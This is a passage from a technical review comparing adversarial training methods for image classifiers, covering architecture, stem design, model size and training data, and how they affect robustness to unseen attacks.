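| Adversarial pixel changes | 80.4 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial pyramid changes | 81.7 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

Training with random pyramid perturbations barely helped, while optimising them cut ImageNet-C error by 7.5 points. Optimisation can improve robustness even to random corruptions, probably because it finds changes that the network hasn't yet learned to handle. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.8 points, whereas standard adversarial training lowers it. The clean images in each batch probably account for part of that difference.

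Herrmann and colleagues write that adversarial robustness was not their concern, so they report results only for natural and random shifts. The coarse blocks resemble uneven lighting or fog, so a network trained on them might do better against the fog attack. A UA2 test would be needed to show whether robustness to other optimised attacks also improves.

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* that pyramid adversarial training takes up to seven times as much compute as standard training. This matches five attack steps plus one pass each for the clean and attacked images. They propose learning a single pyramid pattern for the whole dataset instead of a new one for each image.

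### Using both together

Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with L∞ training on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks are all Wide ResNets of the same size, but the network trained with PixMix alone is a much narrower one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, 4/255, and PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
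| L∞, 8/255, and PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix improves both UA2 and clean accuracy at both budgets. The network trained at 4/255 with PixMix beats the one trained at 8/255 without it by 3.7 points of UA2 and 7.1 points of clean accuracy. A developer who wanted more robustness on CIFAR-10 would do better to add PixMix than to double the budget.

One likely reason is that adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images, and PixMix gives them more varied ones. The high UA2 of L∞ training on 50 million generated images fits this explanation, and PixMix takes far less compute than generating so many images. The combination has not been tested in the same way on full ImageNet, where the benefit might be smaller because the training set is much larger.

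A more recent method, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), is designed to recover clean accuracy without augmentation. It trains up to three copies of a network side by side, one on clean images, one on L∞ attacks and one on L2 attacks. It keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically loads that average back into every copy. The average is the final network, so it is no larger than an ordinary one.

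On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that combined clean and L∞ training had 89.1% clean accuracy, compared with 84.3% for standard adversarial training, and its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 1.7 points higher. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 built from all three copies had 65.4% clean accuracy and 35.9% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, compared with 64.0% and 35.0% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is still more than ten points below that of Kaufmann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, and CutMix raises the standard network's clean accuracy by another 2.5 points.

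## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

The experiments on norms, perceptual distances and augmentation mostly used ResNets, which are convolutional. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a ViT-Base and a ConvNeXt-Base, both trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255. The ViT had the higher UA2, although the ConvNeXt was slightly more accurate under the L∞ attack. The ViT's advantage may mean that transformers resist unseen attacks better than convolutional networks, or it may come from differences in how the two networks were trained.

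### How the designs differ

Attention is the best-known difference between a ViT and a convolutional network, but there are others.

- A ViT keeps the same 14 × 14 grid of positions from its first layer to its last, a design called isotropic. A ConvNeXt starts with 56 × 56 positions and reduces them in stages.
- The stem is the first part of the network, which turns pixels into the numbers that later layers process. Both networks normally have a patch stem, which cuts the image into squares that don't overlap and applies one linear step to each. The squares are 16 × 16 pixels in a ViT and 4 × 4 in a ConvNeXt. A convolutional stem shrinks the image more gradually, using several layers of small overlapping filters.
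- ResNets apply a function called ReLU between layers, which has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers and ConvNeXts use GELU, which is similar but smooth.

### Unequal recipes in early comparisons

Early papers reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these papers had compared a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with a ViT-B (about 86 million), using different training data, augmentation and numbers of epochs (passes through the training images). They instead compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million weights. Both reached about 77% clean accuracy after 100 epochs of ordinary training.

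After L∞ adversarial training at 4/255, the ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and DeiT-S kept 35.5%. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the ResNet-50 was enough to close this gap. DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack when it was trained with its usual heavy augmentation from the start, but about 44% when the augmentation was increased gradually over the first ten epochs.

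Bai and colleagues also tried an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image and chooses the textures to fool the network. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which also pastes rectangles onto images. Adding CutMix to the ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

DeiT-S did perform better on corrupted and unusual images, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to attention. But Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) matched transformers on such images with purely convolutional networks in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. They cut the input into patches, enlarged the filters and removed some activation and normalisation layers.

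The adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S from Bai's study are about equally accurate under L∞ attacks, but the ViT-S is much more accurate under unseen L2 and L1 attacks. Singh and colleagues measured the ResNet-50's accuracy at 35.5% under L∞, 18.2% under L2 and 3.9% under L1, compared with 36.6%, 41.4% and 21.8% for the ViT-S. This isn't a general advantage of transformers, however, because a ConvNeXt-T from another group, which has no attention, reached 45.3% under L2 and 21.8% under L1.

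### Patch stems and convolutional stems

To separate these factors, Singh and colleagues trained three small networks, a ViT-S, a ConvNeXt-T and an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, with each kind of stem. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the ViT's 16 × 16 patches and constant resolution but uses convolutions instead of attention, so comparing the two isolates the effect of attention fairly well. The convolutional stem has four layers in the ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S and two in the ConvNeXt-T. It adds at most 3.3% to the number of weights and 8.8% to the computation.

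All training used L∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images with budgets of 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1. The L2 and L1 attacks were unseen in training, and the study includes no non-Lp attacks such as warps or weather. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the final training recipe.

| Network | Stem | Clean | L∞ | L2, unseen | L1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
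| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patch | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | patch | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

With patch stems, the three networks are within 1.4 points of one another under L2 attacks and 0.2 points under L1. The convolutional stem raises all three by 10 to 13 points on both unseen attacks. At this size the stem matters far more than attention, since the ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt score about the same when their stems match. Under L∞ attacks the convolutional stem improves the ConvNeXt by only 0.9 points, so a developer who tested only against those attacks might not think it worthwhile.

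Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps so much, even after running ablations. On the ConvNeXt, larger, overlapping filters (7 × 7 pixels, moving four pixels at a time) gave 38.4% accuracy under L2 attacks, hardly more than the patch stem's 38.1%, so overlap alone is not enough. With two layers, L2 accuracy rose as the first filter got smaller, from 38.8% at 7 × 7 to 44.2% at 5 × 5 and 47.8% at 3 × 3.

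This suggests that small first filters are what matters, but two other results complicate that explanation. The difference between 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 filters disappeared once both versions had full ordinary training before adversarial training. In the ViT, a stem with two layers of 7 × 7 filters raised L2 accuracy from 37.4% to 46.2% and L1 accuracy from 16.5% to 32.3%.

The rest of the network also affects robustness. InternImage, a convolutional network whose filters can change shape to suit the image, normally has a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patch stem lowered L2 accuracy only from 48.5% to 47.2%, and L1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. Even with the patch stem, InternImage was about nine points more accurate under L2 attacks than a ConvNeXt-T with the same kind of stem and training schedule.

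### Pretraining, augmentation and longer training

Singh and colleagues built up their training recipe in stages. They first trained from random weights with random cropping as the only augmentation, then switched to starting from an ordinary trained ImageNet classifier. Next they added heavy augmentation, including Mixup and CutMix, and finally extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. Each cell gives accuracy under the L∞ attack, followed by accuracy under the unseen L2 attack.

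| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patch | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | ViT-S, patch | ViT-S, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, cropping | 37.1 / 28.9 | 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 35.5 | 34.4 / 39.2 |
| Plus clean pretraining | 41.6 / 42.4 | 42.2 / 42.4 | 39.1 / 34.5 | 44.3 / 47.1 |
| Plus heavy augmentation | 46.5 / 38.1 | 47.5 / 47.8 | 39.2 / 37.3 | 44.0 / 47.1 |
| Plus 300 epochs | 48.6 / 38.0 | 49.5 / 48.4 | 44.0 / 37.5 | 48.1 / 50.4 |

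Clean pretraining raised L∞ accuracy in all four networks by 4.5 to 9.9 points, while its effect on L2 accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 13.5. The benefit of the convolutional stem depended on the training recipe. In the ConvNeXt, clean pretraining removed the L2 gap between stems, but heavy augmentation then reopened it by lowering L2 accuracy by 4.3 points with the patch stem and raising it by 5.4 with the convolutional stem.

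Pretraining also made heavy augmentation possible from the first epoch. Without pretraining, a ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation, and Bai's team had needed a gradual schedule to train DeiT-S.

Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, gave about the same L∞ accuracy as starting from one pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The difference was +0.2 points for a ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 for the same network after 300 epochs and −0.4 for a ViT-B. Singh and colleagues report only clean and L∞ accuracy for these runs, so extra pretraining data might still affect robustness to unseen attacks.

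Most other settings had small effects on L∞ accuracy. Using one attack step per batch instead of two lowered the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 47.5% to 46.4%. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, had little effect below the default value, but ten times the default cut the same network's accuracy to 27.5%. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels raised a ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, although a larger image gives an L∞ attacker more values to change. Under L2, larger images helped only marginally when the perturbation allowed per pixel stayed constant.

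### The same comparison in larger networks

The effect of the stem shrinks as the networks grow. Singh and colleagues used clean pretraining, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs for all of these results. Each cell gives accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

| Network | Weights (millions) | L∞ | L2, unseen | L1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 39.2 / 44.0 | 37.3 / 47.1 | 16.2 / 25.9 |
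| ViT-M | 39 | 47.2 / 48.8 | 49.0 / 50.6 | 29.2 / 28.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 50.0 / 52.6 | 52.1 / 54.4 | 33.1 / 31.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.1 / 47.8 | 14.9 / 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 52.3 / 52.4 | 43.8 / 50.9 | 19.5 / 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 54.3 / 54.4 | 48.5 / 50.1 | 23.7 / 24.8 |

In the small ViT, the convolutional stem adds about ten points on each unseen attack. In the ViT-B, it adds 2.2 points under L2 but subtracts 1.9 under L1. Singh and colleagues write that the ViT-M with a convolutional stem beats its patch version on both seen and unseen attacks, but in their own L1 results the patch version does better. The stem's benefit also shrinks with size in the ConvNeXts, though more slowly. Size may not be the only cause, since the networks started from clean weights that were trained differently. The ViT-M's weights, for instance, were trained with lighter augmentation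 than the others.

The two families differ at the largest size, where the ViT-B beats the ConvNeXt-B on both unseen attacks, L2 and L1, with either stem, but trails under L∞. The gap on unseen attacks is wider after 250 epochs with convolutional stems. The ViT-B then reaches 56.3% accuracy under L2 and 32.1% under L1, against 49.1% and 23.3% for the ConvNeXt-B, which still leads under L∞ by 56.1% to 54.7%. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, but a developer worried about unseen Lp attacks would have reason to choose the ViT.

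### Attacks outside the Lp norms

The two Base networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested allow a similar comparison on non-Lp attacks. The table splits their UA2 scores into the eight core attacks, in per cent. (One table in the paper gives the ConvNeXt's training budget as 8/255 and another as 4/255. Its clean accuracy of 76.1% fits the smaller budget better.)

| Attack | ViT-Base | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT's lead |
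|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 52.6 | 39.0 | 13.6 |
| Gabor | 19.5 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 26.3 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| Pixel | 11.9 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| Glitch | 13.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| Wood | 47.2 | 47.9 | −0.7 |
| Snow | 27.1 | 30.2 | −3.1 |

The JPEG attack accounts for about half of the ViT's total lead. Without it, the ViT would average 22.0% and the ConvNeXt 20.0%. The JPEG attack closely resembles an L2 pixel attack, and in Singh's experiments the ViT-B also beat the ConvNeXt-B under unseen L2 attacks. The two sets of results therefore support each other, but mainly for attacks that resemble pixel noise. On warps, wood grain and snow, the networks are within about three points of each other and neither is consistently ahead. With only one network of each kind, differences in training could explain gaps of that size.

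Kaufmann and colleagues don't say who adversarially trained these two networks or how, so the causes are hard to separate. The stem type probably doesn't explain the whole JPEG gap, because swapping the stem in Singh's networks of this size changed accuracy against unseen L2 attacks by only about two points.

The training recipe is a stronger candidate explanation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, also trained a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255. Singh's team measured its accuracy under L2 attacks, which it had not been trained on, as 44.7%, compared with 48.5% for their ConvNeXt-B with a patch stem. This 3.8-point gap between recipes is about as large as the 3.6-point gap between Singh's ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B with patch stems.

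Attention may still contribute to robustness. Liu's team also trained a Swin-B, which uses attention but reduces its resolution in stages like a ConvNeXt. In Singh's tests, it beat Liu's ConvNeXt-B by 3.2 points under L2 and 2.7 under L1, but by only 0.3 under L∞. However, the small isotropic ConvNeXt, which has no attention, matched the ViT-S on unseen attacks. Singh's team did not train an isotropic ConvNeXt at Base size, where the ViT's advantage appears. The most direct test of whether attention matters would be to train one with the same recipe as a ViT-B and run the eight core attacks on both.

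Larger surveys also leave open whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. ARES-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers 55 ImageNet models and plots accuracy over many perturbation budgets instead of reporting it at one, because earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about transformers by choosing different budgets. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and that Swin does best, with more than 60% accuracy under L∞ attacks at 4/255. But their own Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B nearly tied in Singh's tests, which suggests that much of this advantage is over older networks such as ResNet.

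ARES-Bench tests L∞ and L2 attacks and corrupted and unusual images, but not optimised fog or warps. On its ten sets of unattacked images, which include ordinary ImageNet photographs as well as corrupted ones, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B averaged 42.9% accuracy and the ViT-B 39.1%. This further suggests that the ViT's advantage, where it has one, is specific to certain optimised attacks.

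Transformers also appear to have weaknesses that UA2 doesn't measure. A review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), reports that ViT, DeiT and Swin lose accuracy faster than ResNets under phase perturbations, which treat the image as a sum of waves and shift the waves' positions rather than adding noise to the pixels. The review also says that many early claims about ViT robustness were based on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Little theory explains the differences. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

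## Does a larger adversarially trained model resist more unseen attacks?

The ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-Base that Kaufmann and colleagues tested have more than twice the UA2 of their L∞-trained ResNet-50. They also have about 3.5 times as many weights, which suggests that larger networks resist more unseen attacks. That suggestion combines three separate questions:

- Does accuracy under the training attack rise with size?
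- Does accuracy under unseen attacks rise with size?
- Does accuracy under unseen attacks rise faster, so that a larger network loses less when the attack changes?

Accuracy under the training attack almost always rises as models get larger. Accuracy under unseen Lp attacks usually rises too, but there is no good evidence that it rises faster. The evidence on attacks outside the Lp norms comes from only a few networks.

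### Three networks under the eight core attacks

All three networks in the table were trained against L∞ attacks. The L∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and the last column gives UA2 divided by that accuracy.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Training budget | L∞ accuracy | UA2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 8/255 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 | 4/255 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 0.38 |
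| ViT-Base | 87 | 4/255 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 0.45 |

From the ResNet-50 to the ConvNeXt-Base, L∞ accuracy rises by 19.1 points and UA2 by 12.3. UA2 grows by a larger factor, 2.2 compared with 1.5, so the ratio of UA2 to L∞ accuracy increases.

The ratio can rise with size even if size gives no extra carryover. The line UA2 = 0.64 × (L∞ accuracy) − 15 fits both the ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt-Base. If every network followed it, a larger network with higher L∞ accuracy would have a higher ratio, but its UA2 would be exactly what its L∞ accuracy predicts. The ViT-Base is about four points above this line, but size can't explain the difference because the ConvNeXt-Base is the same size.

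The choice of norm can matter as much as size. The ResNet-50 with L2 training has a ratio of 0.41, higher than the ConvNeXt-Base's, with little more than a quarter of the weights. (L∞ is itself an unseen attack for that network, so its ratio means something slightly different.)

The ConvNeXt-Base's advantage over the L∞-trained ResNet-50 also varies by attack. The ConvNeXt-Base is 32 points more accurate on JPEG, 24 on wood, and 11 to 15 on snow, elastic and Gabor. It is less than five points more accurate on pixel and kaleidoscope, and 1.5 points less accurate on glitch.

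Adversarial training raises UA2 more in the larger network and lowers its clean accuracy less. At 4/255 it raised the ResNet-50's UA2 by 6.3 points, from 1.6 to 7.9, and lowered its clean accuracy by 12.2 points. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-Base scores 12.6 points higher on UA2 than an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size, which scores 9.7, and its clean accuracy is 7.7 points lower. This is the strongest evidence in the later edition that size helps adversarial training, though it comes from one pair of networks of each size.

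### What differs besides size

The ResNet-50 in the table was trained at twice the budget of the other two networks, and a larger budget raises UA2. When trained at 4/255, a ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 7.9. Its L∞ accuracy would probably be about the same as that of the ResNet-50 in the table, which scored 33.8% under two parts of AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues measured two other ResNet-50s trained at 4/255 and found 33.2% and 35.5% under AutoAttack. The ratio of UA2 to L∞ accuracy would then be about 0.2, so matching the budgets would widen the gap between the ResNet-50 and the larger networks.

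Architecture is harder to separate from size. Bai and colleagues raised the L∞ accuracy of a ResNet-50, an older design, by about nine points just by changing the activation function. Pretraining also matters. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, starting from an ordinary trained classifier changed a small network's accuracy under unseen L2 attacks by up to 17.5 points.

Even within one family, a training recipe that suits a small network can fail on a large one, making extra size appear to reduce robustness. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained three sizes of the XCiT transformer with one-step attacks in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). The largest, XCiT-L12, had 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has less than half as many weights. Under a weaker ten-step PGD attack, the larger network was slightly ahead, 52.22% to 51.50%.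 Retraining it with two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

A clean test of size would train at least three sizes of one family and hold these things fixed:

- the norm and the budget of the training attack, and the number of attack steps, with enough steps for the largest network
- the starting weights, or at least the data and method behind them
- the training images, the augmentation and the number of images seen
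- the stem and the resolution of the test images

The tester would also train a model of each size without adversarial training, repeat every run with several random seeds, and run the eight core attacks with a stronger search than plain PGD. A large network may need more data than a small one to use its capacity, so using the same training recipe for every size could favour the smaller networks. To check for this, the tester could run the series twice, once with a small training set and once with a large one.

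### Size steps with nearly the same recipe

No published test of non-Lp attacks seems to meet these conditions, but several tests of L1 and L2 attacks come close. Singh and colleagues ran the same attacks on networks that other teams had adversarially trained with L∞ attacks at 4/255. Each row of the table compares a smaller and a larger network that one team trained in almost the same way, and each cell gives their accuracies in that order. RobArch is a family of convolutional networks that its designers tuned for robustness.

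| Networks | Weights (millions) | L∞ | L2, unseen | L1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 25 / 69 | 33.2 / 38.1 | 18.9 / 22.1 | 3.8 / 4.5 |
| RobArch-S, RobArch-L | 26 / 104 | 44.1 / 48.9 | 39.9 / 39.5 | 15.5 / 14.7 |
| XCiT-S12, XCiT-L12 | 26 / 104 | 41.8 / 47.6 | 46.2 / 49.4 | 22.7 / 23.7 |
| ViT-S, ViT-B | 22 / 87 | 39.2 / 43.0 | 32.2 / 47.3 | 10.5 / 27.1 |

L∞ accuracy rises in every row, by 3.8 to 5.8 points. Accuracy under the unseen L2 attack falls slightly in one row and rises by 15 points in another. The 15-point gain starts from a ViT-S that was unusually weak on unseen attacks. Another team's ViT-S had lower L∞ accuracy but scored 41.4% under L2. In Singh and colleagues' own networks, increasing size raised accuracy under unseen attacks more than L∞ accuracy when the networks had patch stems, and less when they had convolutional stems. Most likely,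 some small networks have a particular weakness on unseen attacks, which a larger size or a better stem can remove. Where that weakness is absent, accuracy under unseen attacks grows more slowly than L∞ accuracy.

An attack with a larger budget than the one used in training is also unseen, though it is a mild case. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 and a much wider network, WRN-28-10, with the same settings at several L∞ budgets, then tested each trained model at every budget. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, in per cent. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes.

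| Training budget | Test budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1/255 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| 1/255 | 8/255 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 48.2 | 54.4 |
| 2/255 | 8/255 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 21.5 | 15.3 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 42.6 | 47.6 |
| 4/255 | 8/255 | 36.6 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
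| 8/255 | 8/255 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 36.8 | 39.6 |

The larger network is more robust than the small one whenever the test budget matches the training budget. When the test budget is four or eight times the training budget, the larger network is no more robust and usually less so. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, when both networks were trained at 2/255, the larger one was six points ahead in tests at 2/255 and six points behind at 8/255.

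Hou and Liu's main point is that a network nearly always does best at the budget it trained on. Their results also suggest that a larger network can specialise more in that budget, perhaps because it has more capacity to fit the training attack. They tested small networks on small images, and a larger L∞ budget is a different test from fog or warping, but this is the most direct evidence that extra size can reduce the carryover of robustness to unseen attacks.

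### Adversarial training on a billion images

Until 2024 the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had about 200 million weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one with a billion weights on more than a billion images. Their method, AdvXL, reduces the compute needed for most of the training.

1. In pretraining, shrink every image to 112 × 112 pixels and attack it with a single gradient step. A ViT that cuts the image into 16 × 16 squares then processes 49 squares instead of 196, so the compute falls to a quarter. (The largest networks used 84 × 84 images and two steps.)
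2. Fine-tune on about 38 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, with three attack steps.
3. For the two largest networks, finish with 6.4 million images at 336 × 336 pixels.

On ImageNet alone, a ViT-B trained this way had 52.5% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 54.5% for one trained on full-size images throughout. Without the short second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%. Using two or three attack steps instead of one made no difference in pretraining, but in fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%.

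Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues replaced the classifier's fixed list of classes with a frozen text encoder from a CLIP-type model. The network trains on CLIP's contrastive loss, and the attacker changes the pixels, within an L∞ bound, to raise that loss.

The next table shows how much model size and training data each add to accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, the attack type used in training. All the networks also trained on ImageNet.

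| Network | Extra data | Images in pretraining | Clean | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
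| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

(The counts include repeats. DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion images, so the network saw each about four times.)

Going from ViT-L to ViT-H adds only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, but 2.2 with the larger ImageNet-21k. More data and longer training together raise the ViT-H by 13.3 points, far more than the 2.4 gained by going from ViT-B to ViT-H on ImageNet. More data helps even without longer training, since ImageNet-21k added 1.4 points to the ViT-L for the same number of images seen. Singh and colleagues found almost no benefit from ImageNet-21k, but they used it only for ordinary pretraining, whereas Wang and colleagues also trained adversarially on the extra images.

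These figures don't cover unseen attacks. Wang and colleagues report those results for only two of their own networks. The table compares the two networks with the best earlier network on L1 and L2, a ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues. All four rows use AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | L∞ | L2, unseen | L1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
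| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels | 198 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Same ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 pixels | 198 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-H, DataComp-1B | about 630 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g, DataComp-1B | 1,013 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

(The paper lists 304 million weights for the ViT-H. That is the usual size of a ViT-L, so it is probably a misprint.)

The ViT-g is more accurate than the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, by 14.2 points under L2 attacks and 12.9 under L1. Wang and colleagues describe this as exceptional generalisation. The gains are large and probably real, but testing the same ConvNeXt-L on larger images, with no further training, adds 9.2 points under L2 and 11.6 under L1, as the first two rows show.

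Larger images weaken L1 and L2 attacks because the limit on the total change stays the same while the number of values grows. An image 336 pixels across has 338,688 values, 2.25 times as many as one 224 pixels across. The average change allowed per value falls by 56% under L1 and by a third under L2, while under L∞ it stays at 4/255. Wang and colleagues presumably tested at 336 pixels, the resolution of the last training stage, so the row for 320 pixels is the fair comparison. Compared with the row for 224 pixels, the ViT-g's lead under L1 would be 24.5 points, but about half of that would come from resolution.

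The ViT-g gains 11.6 points over the fair baseline under L∞, 14.2 under L2 and 12.9 under L1, so accuracy under the unseen attacks improves about as much as under the training attack. The slightly larger gains under the unseen attacks may come partly from the change from ConvNeXt to ViT, because ViTs already did better than ConvNeXts on unseen Lp attacks at Base size. Singh and colleagues' best ViT-B, with 87 million weights, is slightly more accurate under L2 (56.3%) than under L∞ (54.7%), even at 224 pixels. The ViT-g, nearly twelve times larger, is slightly less accurate under L2 than under L∞. This comparison gives no evidence that scale helps robustness carry over to L2, though L1 accuracy did move somewhat closer to L∞ accuracy.

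Wang and colleagues tested unseen attacks on only one pair of models that differed in size alone, ViT-H and ViT-g. ViT-g scored 1.2 points higher under L∞, 0.6 under L2 and 0.7 under L1. With a test set of 5,000 images, differences this small could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues tested only Lp attacks, so they published no UA2 for the largest adversarially trained networks. Anyone with enough compute could measure it, because the code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), offers the weights of both networks for download.

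Later work has used generated images instead of photographs from the web. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, half a point above the ViT-g. During training, the loss oscillated and the networks began to overfit to the training attacks, and the paper proposes strategies to limit both problems. Synthetic data can therefore match web data under the standard attack, but a single AutoAttack score gives no evidence about robustness to warps or weather.

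### More data at a fixed network size

Kaufmann and colleagues provide the best evidence that extra data helps against non-Lp attacks. They tested WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, some trained on the original images and others on 50 million generated ones.

| Training attack | Training images | Budget | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | original | 8/255 | 86.1 | 41.5 |
| L∞ | generated | 4/255 | 92.4 | 51.5 |
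| L2 | original | 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| L2 | generated | 0.5 | 95.2 | 51.2 |

The training budgets differ, which probably hides part of the benefit of the generated data. For their comparison with PixMix, Kaufmann and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the original images with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. Its UA2 was 37.3 at 4/255 and 41.4 at 8/255. The second score almost equals the 41.5 in the table, so the two training methods seem comparable, and 37.3 is the better baseline for the network with generated data. Against that baseline, the extra images would add about 14 points of UA2 instead of 10. The same adjustment isn't possible for L2, but a smaller budget probably understates the gain there too.

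Clean accuracy was also 6 to 13 points higher with the generated images, partly because of the smaller budgets. This explains only part of the UA2 gain. Under the eight attacks, the network trained with L∞ attacks on generated data keeps 56% of its clean accuracy, and the one trained on original data keeps 48%.

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on full ImageNet with UA2. CIFAR-10's small training set makes a benefit from extra data easier to show. The gains also have a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites CIFAR-10 experiments in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fooled people too.

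Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 ordinary networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with attacks that don't use gradients. The alterations include coloured geometric masks, random damage and artistic renditions, with no limit on their size. Attack success, the share of images a network had labelled correctly that it got wrong once they were altered, fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights but by only 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images.

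In that study, size matters more than data, the opposite of the AdvXL results. Both findings can be true, because ordinary training on huge datasets differs from attacking every image in them. Larger networks also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so the figure for each factor includes part of the other's effect. The image alterations were not optimised against the networks, so the study is closer to a test on common corruptions than to UA2, and those two kinds of test have already ranked networks in opposite orders.

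### Hardened CLIP-type encoders

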